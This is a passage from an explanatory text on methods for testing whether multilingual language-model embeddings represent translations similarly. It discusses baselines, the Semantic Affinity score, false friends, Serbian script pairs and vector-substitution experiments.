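For words with unrelated forms, the difference is only 0.04. If the differences between individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 / √150, or about 0.016, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.07. That would be evidence of a small effect, but not that translations lie close together. The matching can also miss differences in topic. "Dog" and "собака" may be closer to each other than to a word about weather because both occur in texts about pets.

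The choice of baseline determines what the test measures. Gong's benchmark of 13 embedding models compares translations with different words in the same language, using a score called Semantic Affinity:

SA = *D*(same language) / (*D*(same language) + *D*(translations))

where *D* is the average cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine. LaBSE, which learned from translation pairs, scored 0.70, while XLM-R scored 0.45. Gong describes scores below 0.50 as "non-alignment".

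That label can mislead. Suppose the average cosine is 0.45 between English–Chinese translations, 0.55 between different words in one language, and 0 between non-translations across the two languages. The distances are then 0.45 within a language and 0.55 between translations, so SA is 0.45, the same as XLM-R's score. Yet a word is typically far closer to its translation than to any other word in the other language. A low SA shows that language strongly influences the vectors, but only matched pairs from both languages can show whether meaning does too.

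### Repeating the test

These comparisons should use the full vectors, not a map. Repeating a map with other random seeds tests only whether the drawing is stable. Testing the model's stability requires several models trained from different random starting values. If the 0.04 in the example varied between −0.03 and 0.10 across such models, a single matrix would be weak evidence. Even a stable result could still be an artefact, because every model would have used the same tokeniser and training text.

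False friends, here meaning related words with different meanings, can help separate the effect of origin from that of meaning. Russian "магазин" sounds like "magazine" but usually means "shop", and the Russian for "magazine" is "журнал". The two scripts give these words separate embedding rows, so one can measure whether "магазин" lies closer to "shop" or to "magazine". If many such words lie closer to their true translations, similar sound is unlikely to explain the result. This test doesn't work at the input for false friends that share a row, such as Dutch and English "brand". Earlier experiments also showed that a shared row can outweigh a difference in meaning.

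Serbian allows the opposite comparison because it is written in two alphabets. If the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of a word are closer to each other than matched pairs of different Serbian words are, the model has connected the two spellings. But that connection could be specific to Serbian, so it doesn't show that Serbian and English share a concept. In existing script-change experiments, the answer also depends on which parts of the model one examines.

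### Changing the vectors

Similar vectors may still affect the model's predictions in different ways. Testing this requires changing a vector and observing the effect, for example by putting the vector for "собака" in place of "dog" in an English sentence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Timkey and van Schijndel used when they set coordinates to zero, can measure the change in the predicted probabilities. It is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they differ more. If "собака" changes the predictions less than "погода" ("weather") does, the translation is the better substitute for "dog" in that model.

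A serious weakness of this simple swap is that it tests the whole model more than its embedding matrix. The swap is equivalent to writing a Russian word in an English sentence. A model trained on both languages could continue that sentence sensibly even if the two vectors were at right angles, because its later layers could recover the meaning.

Transferring a difference between word vectors from one language to another is more informative. One subtracts the vector for "dog" from the vector for "cat", adds the result to the vector for "собака" ("dog") in a Russian sentence, and checks whether the model responds as it does to "кошка" ("cat"). This is close to what Reif and colleagues did with capitals, except that they did not take the difference from one language and test it in another. As controls, one can add a random vector of the same length or the difference between two unrelated English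 words. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, the edit must affect only the input at that position, because changing the stored row would also change how the model scores the token as a prediction.

If the transfer works for many word pairs, the model uses a similar direction for the same difference in meaning in both languages. The result wouldn't show whether shared tokens, mixed-language pages or similar patterns of use created that direction. Failure is harder to interpret, because the two languages may have the same arrangement in rotated positions, as in Gaber and colleagues' copies of English, or the model may bring them together only in later layers.

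### When the controls remove meaning

Strict matching can hide a shared concept. Suppose a researcher wants to control for topic and replaces "погода" with "кошка", so that both Russian words name animals. If the matched average in the example rises from 0.22 to 0.27, the remaining difference falls from 0.08 to 0.03. But "dog" and "cat" share much of their meaning, so the lost 0.05 may be what the researcher hoped to find. The stricter comparison tests only whether the vectors distinguish dogs from other animals across languages.

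Excluding names and cognates has a similar drawback, because these words can share a meaning as well as an origin. "Berlin" and "Берлин", for example, refer to the same city. A result that holds only for names is evidence of shared representations for names, but it is weak evidence about ordinary vocabulary. This is a reason to report the groups separately instead of keeping only the hardest one.

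Capitals can also carry meaning. If one merges "Turkey" with "turkey" before looking for translations, the country and the bird share one entry, and neither "Турция" (the country) nor "индейка" (the bird) is a correct match for it. It is better to remove variants only where a dictionary or sample sentences show that both forms mean the same thing.

A cluster of tokens in one script can also hide a shared meaning component. In the earlier illustration with a strong script part, translations had a cosine of 0.2 and unrelated words in the same script had a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting each script's average vector would remove most of the script part. If the meaning parts average out to about zero within each script, translations then have a cosine near 1 and unrelated words have a cosine near 0. The subtraction moves every Cyrillic token by the same vector, so it adds no information about which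 Russian word translates "dog". If "собака" becomes a closer neighbour of "dog" than "погода" is, and the same happens for many such pairs, the embeddings already contained the information that links the translations.
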